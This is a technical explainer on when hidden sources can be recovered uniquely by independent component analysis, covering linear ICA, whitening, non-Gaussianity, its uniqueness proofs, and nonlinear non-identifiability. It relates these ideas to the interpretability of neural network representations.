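# When latent variables can be recovered uniquely: independent component analysis and its extension to Riemannian manifolds

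## What it means to recover a latent variable uniquely

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of statistical methods that split observed data into the hidden quantities behind them, assuming those quantities vary independently. In the standard example, several microphones in a room each record a mixture of several speakers' voices, and ICA recovers the separate voices from the recordings alone. ICA theory gives the conditions under which the data allow only one such answer. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained neural networks, now ask whether the separate concepts behind a network's inputs can be read from its internal numbers in only one way. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) introduced the newest variant, Riemannian ICA, to address this question around one data point at a time, without a single model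 of how all the data arose.

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of black images that each contain one white square. Only the horizontal position of the square's centre, $p$, and its half-side, $r$, vary, so a network that compresses and rebuilds these images needs only two numbers per image. An analyst might find that one number follows position and the other follows size, and conclude that the network has a direction for size. But another training run might have produced $p+r$ and $p-r$, the positions of the right and left edges, which describe the square just as completely. The analyst would then have labelled the two numbers "right edge" and "left edge" with equal confidence.

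Position and size are latent variables here, meaning unobserved quantities that vary between data points and help to produce the data. ICA papers usually call them sources, and "factors" means the same thing. The mixing function, or decoder, $f$ maps the sources $s$ to the observed data, $x = f(s)$. For the square, $f$ maps position and size to the picture. An encoder $h$ maps data to a representation. In a neural network, the representation is a vector of activations, the numbers the network computes for an input at a given layer. A representation is disentangled when each coordinate depends on only one source. If position and size are the sources, $(p, r)$ is disentangled and the pair of edges is not.

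Nothing said so far shows that position and size, rather than the two edges, are the sources. ICA chooses between these descriptions by requiring the sources to be statistically independent. Two quantities are independent when knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other, so their joint density is a product, $p_s(s) = \prod_i p_i(s_i)$. Suppose the centre is uniformly distributed between −0.2 and 0.2, and the half-side, independently, between 0.1 and 0.5. The two edges then have zero correlation but are still dependent. A left edge at 0.1 forces the right edge to 0.3, while a left edge at −0.3 allows the right edge to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7. Position and size are independent, so they are the sources. If the process that generated the images had picked the two edges independently, the edges would be the sources.

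### Identifiability and the ambiguities that remain

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the formal definition. A model is a set of probability distributions $P_\theta$, one for each setting $\theta$ of its parameters, and it is identifiable if

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2 .$$

Coin tosses illustrate identifiability. If a coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, the long-run share of heads equals $\theta$, so the model is identifiable. If a computer instead draws a Gaussian number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" whenever the number is positive, the long-run share of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same probability of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation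 of 4. More tosses or a better fitting procedure can't distinguish these two cases, because the model assigns them the same distribution of tosses.

Strict equality is usually too much to ask. The working definition lets two solutions differ by a transformation $T$ from a stated set $\mathcal{T}$: whenever two parameter settings give the same data distribution, their encoders must satisfy $h_{\theta_1} = T \circ h_{\theta_2}$ for some $T$ in $\mathcal{T}$. The set $\mathcal{T}$ is the ambiguity, and a smaller set means a stronger result. Three sets recur in the literature, here from the weakest result to the strongest:

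- Invertible linear maps. The recovered vector is $As$ for some unknown invertible matrix $A$. An analyst who has labels for size can still find a direction that tracks it, but the coordinate axes have no meaning of their own, and distances and angles may be distorted.
- Rotations, usually together with reflections. Lengths and angles are now correct, and only the orientation of the axes is unknown. Up to scale and a sign, the two edges of the square are position and size turned by 45 degrees.
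- Signed permutations with scaling. Each recovered coordinate is one source, in an unknown order, with an unknown sign and in an unknown unit. Once every coordinate has unit variance, only order and sign remain, which for two sources leaves eight possibilities in place of a continuum.

Nobody expects to remove the ambiguities of order and sign. As Nelson and colleagues point out, there is no reasonable way to decide whether a horizontal coordinate should run from left to right or from right to left. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, list another standard ambiguity, in which each recovered coordinate is a smooth, invertible but possibly nonlinear function of one source. For example, a network may store the square's area where the analyst expected its side length.

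The word "identifiable" also covers two claims, which Nelson and colleagues separate. Statistical identifiability means that retraining the same model gives the same representation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the sources that generated the data. Each holds up to a stated ambiguity.

For the statistical claim, they compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, at the last layer before the output. Pairing the coordinates one to one left an average error of 0.219 times the representation's diameter. The best linear map between the copies reduced the error to 0.131. Some improvement was certain because a linear map has far more freedom than a pairing, but the copies do agree better as whole spaces than coordinate by coordinate. The agreement is also approximate, which is why their definitions allow a small error.

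The structural claim can be tested only when the sources are known, as they are for the square. There, it holds if every successful training run recovers position and size up to order, sign and scale. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, since runs that all match the truth also match one another. The converse is false, so agreement between training runs does not prove that a representation is correct. For example, fitting a straight line to plentiful data from a curved relationship gives the same slope every time, although the process that generated the data has no such slope.

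### How densities change with the coordinates

Most proofs about latent variables compare the density of the data with the density of the sources. If the mixing function is invertible and $J$ is its matrix of first derivatives, the change-of-variables formula is

$$\log p_s(s) = \log p_x(x) + \log \lvert \det J \rvert .$$

The determinant measures how much the mixing function stretches a small volume, and stretching thins the density out.

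In one dimension, $J$ is a slope. Suppose the side length $\ell$ of a square is uniform between 0 and 1, and we observe its area, $a = \ell^2$. The slope is $2\ell$, so the area has density $1/(2\ell) = 1/(2\sqrt{a})$, which decreases with $a$ even though the side length is uniform. A tenth of the squares have sides between 0.1 and 0.2, and their areas lie between 0.01 and 0.04. Another tenth have sides between 0.9 and 1, and their areas are spread over a much longer interval, from 0.81 to 1.

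The formula also shows where rotations come from. Suppose the sources are independent standard Gaussians and the mixing is a rotation $U$. The Gaussian density depends only on the length $\lVert s \rVert$. A rotation leaves lengths alone and has a determinant of size 1, so the observed density is

$$p_x(x) = (2\pi)^{-n/2} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert U^\top x\rVert^2\right) = (2\pi)^{-n/2} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2\right),$$

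in which $U$ no longer appears. No data set, however large, contains any information about the rotation. Every rotated version of the sources also has independent coordinates, so independence alone does not settle the matter; linear ICA gets its uniqueness by requiring that at most one source be Gaussian.

### Scoring a recovery

When the true sources are available, as in a synthetic test, the usual score for recovery is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) credits its use in this field to Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes the procedure, which starts by computing the correlation between every true source and every recovered coordinate. An assignment algorithm then pairs sources with coordinates one to one to maximize the total absolute correlation. The MCC is the average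 absolute correlation over these pairs. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect recovery up to order, sign and scale. The MCC can also be computed between two training runs without the true sources, in which case it measures statistical identifiability.

A middling MCC makes recovery look better than it is. When the two edges of the square are compared with its position and size, using the ranges given earlier, all four correlations have magnitude 0.71. The MCC is therefore 0.71, even though each coordinate mixes both sources equally. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) notes that some recent implementations average squared correlations instead. They would give 0.5 in this case.

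Joshi and colleagues built artificial encoders to test when the MCC is misleading. When the true sources are strongly correlated with each other, the MCC approaches 1 even if the representation thoroughly mixes them. It also doesn't fall when sources are missing. An encoder that kept only one of ten independent sources still scored 1. With few samples, the search for the best pairing picks up chance correlations, which raise the score. In one setting, with half as many coordinates as samples, pure noise scored 0.83. An MCC computed from a few hundred samples of a language model's thousands of coordinates is therefore nearly uninformative without a noise baseline.

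### Lengths and shortest paths on curved spaces

In some cases distances can be recovered but coordinates cannot, and describing these cases requires some geometry. A manifold is a space that looks flat up close but may curve on a larger scale, like the surface of a sphere. A Riemannian metric is a rule that gives, at each point, the length of any small step and the angle between any two steps. On a globe, one degree of longitude is about 111 kilometres at the equator and half that at 60 degrees north, and the metric gives this conversion at every point. A geodesic is a curve that is locally the shortest path; on a sphere, the geodesics are the great circles that long-distance flights roughly follow. Curvature measures the departure from flat geometry. On a sphere, a triangle with one corner at the north pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way around from each other, has three right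 angles. They add up to 270 degrees, compared with 180 in a flat triangle.

The images of the square also form a manifold, a two-dimensional surface inside the space of all possible images. We can measure a step on this surface by how much of the picture changes. Moving a large square slightly to the right changes more pixels than moving a small one the same distance, because its vertical edges are longer. The length of a step in position therefore depends on the square's size, as the length of a degree of longitude depends on latitude. A straight line between two images in pixel space is a cross-fade, which passes through pictures of two faint squares, while the geodesic between them stays on the surface. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) describes the geodesic as the shortest curve along the set of outputs that the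 decoder can produce.

Flight distances stay the same if someone redraws the grid of latitude and longitude, which makes geometry attractive when coordinates are ambiguous. But the metric must come from something other than the arbitrary coordinates. When Syrota and colleagues trained the same kind of model twice on gene-activity data, similar clusters of cells appeared both times, but the straight-line distances between clusters in the latent space changed considerably. Riemannian ICA takes a metric as input and builds its coordinates from geodesics through a chosen data point, with a correction for curvature.

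### Why interpretability needs uniqueness

A concept label attaches to a direction, a coordinate or a part of a network. If many equivalent choices fit the evidence, the label reflects the analyst's choice as much as the network. Even a small network can allow a surprising number of choices. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search every subnetwork, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates.

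Large models show the problem too. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers often treat each direction as a concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights on the language model Llama 3 8B. In one large dictionary, only 30% of the directions were shared across runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on an older and smaller model, GPT-2, and found that a direction from one run had a close match in another about 75% of the time. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. In the GPT-2 study, the directions that almost never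 recurred together spanned much the same lower-dimensional subspace in every run, but with different axes each time. This looks like an ambiguity of basis, much like the edges of the square. These unstable directions also seem to matter least, since removing them did little harm to the reconstruction.

A successful edit does not establish uniqueness either. Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector, a fixed direction, to its activations. Let $J$ now be the matrix that converts small changes in activations into changes in the model's output scores. Adding any direction $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$ to a steering vector $v$ leaves its effect on the scores unchanged, since $J(v + v_0) = Jv$. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give this argument and test it on two language models and five traits,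 such as formality and politeness. Random directions perpendicular to the steering vector made a negligible average difference to the measured traits. This experiment is less conclusive than the algebra, because a perpendicular direction need not satisfy $Jv_0 = 0$, and equal effects are informative only where the original vector has a sizeable effect. It does support the modest conclusion that a steering vector that works need not be the only one.

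*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats non-identifiability as the common root of many failures of this kind and recommends that methods display the whole set of equivalent explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, an explanation need only predict and control. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's dictionary as a useful decomposition of the activations, without claiming that it lists the features the model truly uses. This reply is reasonable, and for many purposes such an explanation is enough. For example, someone who wants a larger square can raise $r$ or push the two edges apart and get the same picture. But someone who takes the right-edge coordinate for "size" and raises it alone will also shift the square's centre.

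## Linear mixing and the uniqueness theorem, 1985 to 2004

*Independent Component Analysis*, the 2001 textbook by Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, traces ICA to a problem that the French researchers Hérault, Jutten and Ans studied in 1982. In their simplified model of muscle contraction, two types of sensory signal each mix a joint's angular position with its velocity, and the nervous system must recover position and velocity from these mixtures. Hérault and Jutten's solution was a small neural network with feedback connections, which adjusted its weights until its outputs were uncorrelated even after passing through nonlinear functions. Independent quantities always remain uncorrelated under such functions, but quantities that are merely uncorrelated usually do not.

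Engineers came to call the task blind source separation, "blind" because the analyst knows neither the sources nor the mixing. The 1985 network could separate signals, but researchers then knew little about why such methods worked or when they would fail, according to *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018). Comon established the conditions under which separation works in the early 1990s, most fully in *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994). His proof relied on a theorem about Gaussian variables that Darmois and Skitovich had published independently in 1953.

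### The model and the guarantee

Linear ICA assumes that the data arise as

$$x = As,$$

where $s$ holds $n$ sources and $A$ is an unknown matrix of constants, the mixing matrix. In a tutorial example from Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, the two observations are $x_1 = 2s_1 + 3s_2$ and $x_2 = 2s_1 + s_2$. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The sources are mutually independent, and none is constant.
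- At most one source is Gaussian.
- $A$ is invertible.
- There are as many observations as sources.
- There is no noise.

Let $B$ be any invertible matrix for which the coordinates of $y = Bx$ are independent. By Comon's theorem, every coordinate of $y$ is a nonzero multiple of one source, and each source appears exactly once. Any method that finds independent coordinates therefore recovers the sources up to order, sign and scale. The same conclusion holds if the coordinates of $y$ are only pairwise independent.

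The data do not determine the scales of the sources, because doubling $s_2$ and halving its column of $A$, from $(3, 1)$ to $(1.5, 0.5)$, leaves both observations unchanged. By convention, every source has mean 0 and variance 1.

### Whitening leaves only a rotation

The first half of the work uses nothing but variances and correlations. Since the sources are uncorrelated with unit variance, the covariance matrix of the data is $C = AA^\top$. In the example,

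$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 13 & 7 \\ 7 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Whitening multiplies the data by $C^{-1/2}$, the inverse of the symmetric square root of $C$, so that the new data $\tilde x = C^{-1/2}x$ have identity covariance. The new mixing matrix $Q = C^{-1/2}A$ satisfies $QQ^\top = C^{-1/2}AA^\top C^{-1/2} = I$. It is therefore orthogonal, which means a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. For the example,

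$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{26}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $A$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,1)$, point in directions only 27 degrees apart. The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular.

Whitening reduces the unknown mixing matrix from a general $n \times n$ matrix, which has $n^2$ free entries, to an orthogonal one, which has $n(n-1)/2$ degrees of freedom. With ten sources, this leaves 45 unknowns instead of 100. The covariance matrix cannot determine these remaining unknowns, because rotating whitened data leaves their covariance equal to the identity. Principal component analysis (PCA), the older method that finds uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, cannot determine them either, because it uses only the covariance. Comon therefore presented ICA as an extension of PCA to dependence beyond correlation.

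The two edges of the white square from the previous section are uncorrelated, and so are its position and size. Whitening therefore cannot distinguish between these two descriptions.

### Non-Gaussianity fixes the rotation

A sum of independent variables usually looks more Gaussian than the variables themselves, which is the idea behind the central limit theorem. Any wrong rotation produces such sums, so the correct rotation should be the one whose coordinates look least Gaussian.

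Excess kurtosis makes this idea computable. For a variable $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1, it is $\kappa(y) = E[y^4] - 3$, where $E$ denotes an average over the distribution. A Gaussian has $\kappa = 0$. Flat distributions tend to have negative values, and distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails have positive ones. Kurtosis is convenient because its unnormalized version, $E[y^4] - 3E[y^2]^2$, has two simple properties. Its value for a sum of independent variables is the sum of their individual values, and multiplying a variable by $c$ multiplies its value by $c^4$.

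Take two independent sources, each uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$ so that its variance is 1. The average fourth power is $9/5$, so each source has excess kurtosis $-1.2$. A direction at angle $t$ from the first source gives $y = s_1\cos t + s_2 \sin t$, which also has variance 1. By the two rules,

$$\kappa(y) = -1.2\,(\cos^4 t + \sin^4 t).$$

This equals $-1.2$ on the axes and rises to $-0.6$ at 45 degrees. The analyst doesn't know where the axes are, but can measure the kurtosis of the whitened data in every direction and look for the four directions where it is $-1.2$. These correspond to $s_1$, $s_2$, $-s_1$ and $-s_2$, and all four fit equally well because the order and signs of the sources are ambiguous. The analyst can therefore use kurtosis to choose between the two descriptions of the white square. Its position and size have excess kurtosis $-1.2$, while its two edges, which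 mix them equally, have $-0.6$. For two Gaussian sources the kurtosis is 0 at every angle, so it can't be used to find the sources.

With more sources, a direction with weights $z_i$ on the sources has kurtosis $\sum_i z_i^4\kappa_i$, where $\kappa_i$ is the kurtosis of source $i$. If no $\kappa_i$ is zero, the absolute value of this sum has its local maxima exactly where one weight is $\pm1$ and the rest are 0, so there are $2n$ maxima, two per source.

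Kurtosis has two weaknesses as a measure of non-Gaussianity. It can be zero for a non-Gaussian variable, such as one that takes the values $-\sqrt3$, 0 and $\sqrt3$ with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. It is also sensitive to outliers. In a sample of 1,000 points with unit variance, one value of 10 adds 10 to the average fourth power, which is only 3 for a Gaussian.

A sounder measure uses entropy, which is the average of $-\log p(y)$. Among all variables with a given variance, the Gaussian has the largest entropy. The shortfall from that maximum is the negentropy $J(y)$, which is zero only for a Gaussian. Negentropy also explains why a search for non-Gaussian directions should find independent ones. The mutual information $I$ measures all dependence between coordinates and is zero only when they are independent. For uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance,

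$$I(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \text{constant} - \sum_i J(y_i).$$

The rotation with the least dependence is therefore the one with the greatest total non-Gaussianity. Cardoso (2003), in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*, extended this result to coordinates that may be correlated. In that case, mutual information splits into a correlation term and a non-Gaussianity term.

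### FastICA, Infomax and JADE

Estimating an entropy from samples is hard, so practical algorithms use substitutes. FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja introduced in the late 1990s, measures non-Gaussianity by the average of a chosen function of $w^\top\tilde x$, where $w$ is the direction under test. With $g$ as the derivative of that function, it proceeds as follows:

1. Subtract the mean from the data and whiten them.
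2. Choose a random vector $w$ of length 1.
3. Compute $w^+ = E[\tilde x\, g(w^\top \tilde x)] - E[g'(w^\top \tilde x)]\,w$, using averages over the data.
4. Rescale $w^+$ to length 1 and put it in place of $w$. Repeat from step 3 until the old and new vectors lie along the same line.
5. Take $w^\top\tilde x$ as one source. For the next source, start from a new random vector, and after each update remove its components along the vectors already found before rescaling.

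Step 5 works because whitening has made the directions of different sources perpendicular.

The choice $g(u) = u^3$, which corresponds to kurtosis, shows why the algorithm is fast. If $w$ has weights $z_i$ on the sources, then step 3 replaces each weight by $\kappa_i z_i^3$. Cubing shrinks the smaller weights much more than the largest. For the two uniform sources, if $w$ starts 30 degrees from an axis, it is 10.9 degrees away after one step, 0.4 degrees after two, and about 0.00002 degrees after three. For Gaussian sources every $\kappa_i$ is zero, so step 3 returns the zero vector, which has no direction.

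In practice $g$ is often the hyperbolic tangent, which limits the effect of outliers because it levels off for large values. Hyvärinen showed in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* that almost any error function can be used to build a measure for the search. The choice affects speed and robustness, but with unlimited data, any measure that can separate the sources should give the same answer.

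Infomax, which Bell and Sejnowski published in 1995, brought ICA much wider attention. It passes each output of a linear network through an S-shaped function and adjusts the weights to maximize the entropy of the results. If the slope of each S-shaped function matches the density of a source, this procedure is equivalent to fitting the ICA model by maximum likelihood. The match can be rough. Hyvärinen and Oja note that it is enough to know whether each source has lighter or heavier tails than a Gaussian. If the analyst gets this wrong, the result can be completely wrong.

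JADE (joint approximate diagonalization of eigenmatrices) came from Cardoso's work on fourth-order cumulants, which extend kurtosis to groups of up to four coordinates. For whitened data, these cumulants give a set of matrices, each of the form $QD_kQ^\top$ with $D_k$ diagonal. JADE uses a single rotation to bring all of them as close to diagonal as possible.

### The proof from Darmois and Skitovich

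These algorithms find a rotation that looks right, but they leave open whether a different, equally independent answer exists. The Darmois-Skitovich theorem rules this out. Take independent variables $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and form two weighted sums,

$$v_1 = \sum_i a_i u_i, \qquad v_2 = \sum_i b_i u_i.$$

If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent, every $u_i$ that appears in both sums is Gaussian or constant. Any other shared variable makes the sums dependent, whatever the remaining terms are.

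To derive the theorem on sources, suppose the outputs $y = Bx = Ms$, where $M = BA$, are independent. Column $i$ of $M$ gives the contribution of source $i$ to each output. If a column has more than one nonzero entry, its source appears in at least two independent outputs and must therefore be Gaussian. At most one source is Gaussian, so at least $n-1$ columns have a single nonzero entry. These entries lie in different rows, because otherwise $M$ would not be invertible. If the sources and outputs are scaled to unit variance, $M$ is orthogonal, so the remaining column is perpendicular to the others and can be nonzero only in the row where they are all zero. $M$ therefore only reorders the sources and possibly changes their signs. If the outputs keep their original units, it can also change the sources' scales.

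Pavan and Miranda set out why Darmois-Skitovich itself holds. The proof uses the characteristic function $\Phi_u(\omega) = E[e^{i\omega u}]$, which contains the same information as the distribution of $u$. Characteristic functions of independent variables multiply, so their logarithms add. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent, then

$$\log\Phi_{v_1}(\omega_1) + \log\Phi_{v_2}(\omega_2) = \sum_i \log\Phi_{u_i}(a_i\omega_1 + b_i\omega_2).$$

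No term on the left contains both $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, but terms on the right generally do. If two variables appear in the same proportion in both sums, the proof first merges them into one. A lemma then shows that the mixed parts can cancel only if the functions on the right are polynomials near zero. By a theorem of Marcinkiewicz, the logarithm of a characteristic function can be a polynomial only if the variable is Gaussian or constant. A theorem of Cramér extends this conclusion to the variables that were merged, because if a sum of independent variables is Gaussian, so is each nonconstant term.

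Gaussian variables produce the cancellation. A standard Gaussian has $\log\Phi(\omega) = -\omega^2/2$, so for two of them the $\omega_1\omega_2$ terms cancel after any rotation.

### The proof from second derivatives

A second proof uses the density and also gives a method for computing $A$. For independent sources, the log density is a sum of functions of one variable each, $\log p_s(s) = \sum_i \log p_i(s_i)$. Its derivative with respect to two different sources is therefore zero, so its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is diagonal everywhere. Conversely, if a density is smooth and positive and the Hessian of its log is diagonal everywhere, the coordinates are independent. Theis (2004) used this equivalence in *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* to prove Comon's result without the Darmois-Skitovich theorem.

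Let $W = A^{-1}$, so that $s = Wx$. The change-of-variables formula adds only a constant to the log density, because the mixing is linear, and this constant disappears on differentiation. The chain rule then gives the Hessian in the observed coordinates,

$$H(x) = W^\top D(x)\, W,$$

where $D$ is diagonal with entries $d_i = (\log p_i)''(s_i)$. Only $D$ changes from point to point. $W$ stays the same, so comparing two points can isolate it.

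Lin, in *Factorizing Multivariate Function Classes*, had already made this comparison in 1997. Lin counted the constraints: the mixing matrix has $n(n-1)$ unknowns once scale is set aside, and a symmetric Hessian supplies only half that many, so two points are generally necessary. The two Hessians $H_1$ and $H_2$ lead to a generalized eigenvalue problem, which asks for vectors $v$ and numbers $\lambda$ with

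$$H_2 v = \lambda H_1 v.$$

Each column $a_i$ of $A$ solves $H_2v = \lambda H_1v$. Since $Wa_i$ is the $i$-th unit vector, $H_1a_i$ and $H_2a_i$ are both multiples of the $i$-th row of $W$, and their ratio is $\lambda_i = d_i(x_2)/d_i(x_1)$. If all $n$ ratios differ and $H_1$ is invertible, the only solutions are multiples of these columns, so the equation determines the columns of $A$ up to order and scale.

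For a numerical case, keep the earlier mixing matrix but give each source a density proportional to $1/\cosh s$. The second derivative of its logarithm is $-1/\cosh^2 s$, which equals $-1$ at $s=0$ and about $-0.42$ at $s=1$. Compare the points $x = (0,0)$, where both sources are 0, and $x = (2,2)$, where the first is 1 and the second is 0. The Hessians are

$$H_1 = -\tfrac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -7 \\ -7 & 13 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_2 = -\tfrac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix} 4.42 & -5.26 \\ -5.26 & 7.78 \end{pmatrix}.$$

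The vector $(1,1)$ satisfies $H_2v = 0.42\,H_1v$, and $(3,1)$ satisfies $H_2v = H_1v$. These are the directions of the two columns of $A$, obtained from the curvature of the log density at two points.

For Gaussian sources, $d_i$ is the same everywhere, so every ratio is 1. The two Hessians are then identical, so every vector is a solution. A single Gaussian source does not prevent unique recovery, because its ratio of 1 can still differ from all the others. For smooth non-Gaussian sources, $d_i$ varies continuously, so there are always points where the ratios are distinct.

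After whitening, the Hessian at a single point is enough to identify the source directions. The mixing is then orthogonal, so the Hessian has the form $QDQ^\top$, and its ordinary eigenvectors are the source directions provided the diagonal entries of $D$ are distinct. The proof in the review by Hyvärinen and colleagues uses this argument. Riemannian ICA also works at a single point, but uses a metric in place of whitening.

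Lin tested the two-point method on two mixed audio recordings, using 32,000 samples and ignoring their order in time. Lin estimated the density with a smoothed histogram, in which 394 bins held enough samples to use, and solved the equations for every pair of these bins. The estimated directions formed two peaks, which were within 0.013 and 0.008 radians of the true directions, or less than one degree. Estimates from single pairs were much less reliable, with a spread of about four degrees around each peak. The test also succeeded because the data had only two dimensions. With 20 bins per axis, a histogram in ten dimensions would need about ten trillion bins, so the method would need another way to estimate the density.

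The second-derivative proof covers fewer cases than Darmois-Skitovich. The theorem applies to the uniform sources in the kurtosis example, but their density is flat, so inside its boundaries every second derivative is zero and the Hessian contains no information about $A$. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the same argument works for characteristic functions, which are smooth enough under conditions only slightly stronger than finite variance.

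### What fails without each assumption

Independence matters as much as non-Gaussianity. If points are spread uniformly over a disc, their coordinates are non-Gaussian and uncorrelated but dependent. Because the disc is rotationally symmetric, the excess kurtosis is $-1$ in every direction, and no rotation is better than another. Correlated sources cause a different failure. An algorithm that starts by whitening can return only uncorrelated outputs, so it cannot recover two correlated sources. It still returns outputs when the ICA model is false, but, as Hyvärinen and Oja note, maximizing non-Gaussianity then yields only the directions in which the data look least Gaussian, which need not correspond to the variables that produced the data.

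Non-Gaussian sources can be recovered even when several other sources are Gaussian. With one uniform and two Gaussian sources, the uniform source is recoverable, and the ambiguity is confined to rotations within the plane of the other two. Nearly Gaussian sources are a greater problem in practice. The theorem guarantees that they can be separated given unlimited data, but a kurtosis estimated from 1,000 Gaussian samples has a standard error of about 0.15. If two sources each had excess kurtosis $-0.1$, the excess kurtosis of a projection would differ by only 0.05 between the best and worst angles. Other structure in the data can separate even Gaussian sources, such as differences in how the sources of a time series change over time.

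If $A$ is not invertible, different source values produce the same data. For example, two microphones at the same spot record the same mixture, and under this model the sources can't be separated from the recordings alone. Microphones that are close together still give an invertible $A$, but recovering the sources amplifies recording errors. Suppose $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_1 + 0.9s_2$. Then $s_2 = 10(x_1 - x_2)$, so an error in either recording becomes ten times as large in $s_2$.

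Adding noise to the model makes recovering the mixing matrix a separate problem from recovering the sources. With $x = As + \text{noise}$, knowing $A$ no longer gives the sources exactly, because inverting $A$ transforms the noise along with the signal. The matrix itself may still be recoverable. Independent Gaussian noise adds nothing to the fourth-order cumulants of $x$, because a Gaussian's fourth-order cumulants are zero, so they can still be used to estimate the directions of the columns of $A$. Ordinary whitening no longer works correctly, since the covariance of $x$ now includes the noise. Hyvärinen and colleagues defend the noise-free model partly by arguing that some of the $n$ components can represent noise.

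The remaining restriction is linearity, which is built into the equation $x = As$. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, independence is no longer enough to identify the sources, whatever their distributions.

### More sources than observations

When there are more observations than sources, PCA can usually remove the surplus dimensions first. The case with more sources than observations is called overcomplete. The mixing matrix $A$ then has more columns than rows and no inverse, so recovering the sources is a separate problem from recovering $A$.

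The data can determine the mixing matrix even when there are more sources than observations. For example, three sources that are each zero most of the time might be mixed into two observations. Usually at most one source is active, and the data point then lies on the line through the origin in the direction of that source's column. A scatter plot therefore shows three lines, one for each column. In 2004, Eriksson and Koivunen published general conditions that do not require sparse sources. If no source is Gaussian and no two columns are parallel, the data distribution determines the columns up to order and scale, given the number of sources.

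Fourth-order statistics help explain how so many directions can be recovered. Four observed variables have 10 distinct variances and covariances but 35 distinct fourth-order cumulants. Cardoso was using these cumulants to look for more sources than sensors before Comon's 1994 paper.

The second problem has no unique solution, even without noise. Let the three columns be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and suppose the observation is $(2,2)$. The source values could be $(2-c,\, 2-c,\, c)$ for any number $c$. Choosing among them requires assumptions about how the sources are distributed. If all three have the same Laplace density, a sharply peaked distribution with heavy tails, the most probable choice is the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is $(0,0,2)$. This is a sensible guess when few sources are active at once, but it is wrong if the true values were $(2,2,0)$.

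Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that this model is almost the same as dictionary learning, which usually also allows for noise. Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to a network's activations. Even with a perfectly recovered dictionary, an analyst therefore could not tell which entries had produced a particular activation vector without assuming that few were active at once.

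## Why uniqueness fails for nonlinear mixing, 1999 to 2019

The second-derivative proof for linear ICA relies on a mixing matrix that is the same at every data point. If the mixing is a nonlinear function, $x = f(s)$, its matrix of first derivatives changes from point to point, so each new data point adds unknowns as well as equations. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if $f$ may be any smooth invertible function, there are always infinitely many different sets of independent coordinates.

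Nonlinear ICA can at best recover the sources up to their order and an invertible function of each, because applying such a function to one source leaves it independent of the others. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) use this as their standard of success in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*. Most of the solutions that Hyvärinen and Pajunen constructed fail even this standard, because a single recovered coordinate can depend on several sources.

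### Independent coordinates from any data

One way to build such solutions goes back to Darmois, who published it in 1952. It uses the cumulative distribution value of an observation, which is the fraction of the distribution at or below it. Someone whose height has the value 0.9 is at least as tall as 90% of people. For any continuous variable, these values are uniform between 0 and 1, since a tenth of the population always falls in each tenth of the ranking. For two observed variables, the Darmois construction has two steps:

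1. Replace $x_1$ with its cumulative distribution value, $y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1)$.
2. Replace $x_2$ with its value among only those data points that share the same $x_1$, which is $y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$.

With more variables, the procedure continues in the same way, and each new variable's ranking is conditional on all the earlier ones.

The variables $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent because $y_2$ is uniform at every value of $x_1$, so knowing $y_1$ gives no information about $y_2$. The change-of-variables formula confirms this. The derivative matrix of the construction is triangular, with $p(x_1)$ and $p(x_2 \mid x_1)$ on its diagonal, so its determinant is their product, which is the density of the data. Dividing the density by this determinant gives 1 everywhere, which is the density of two independent uniform variables.

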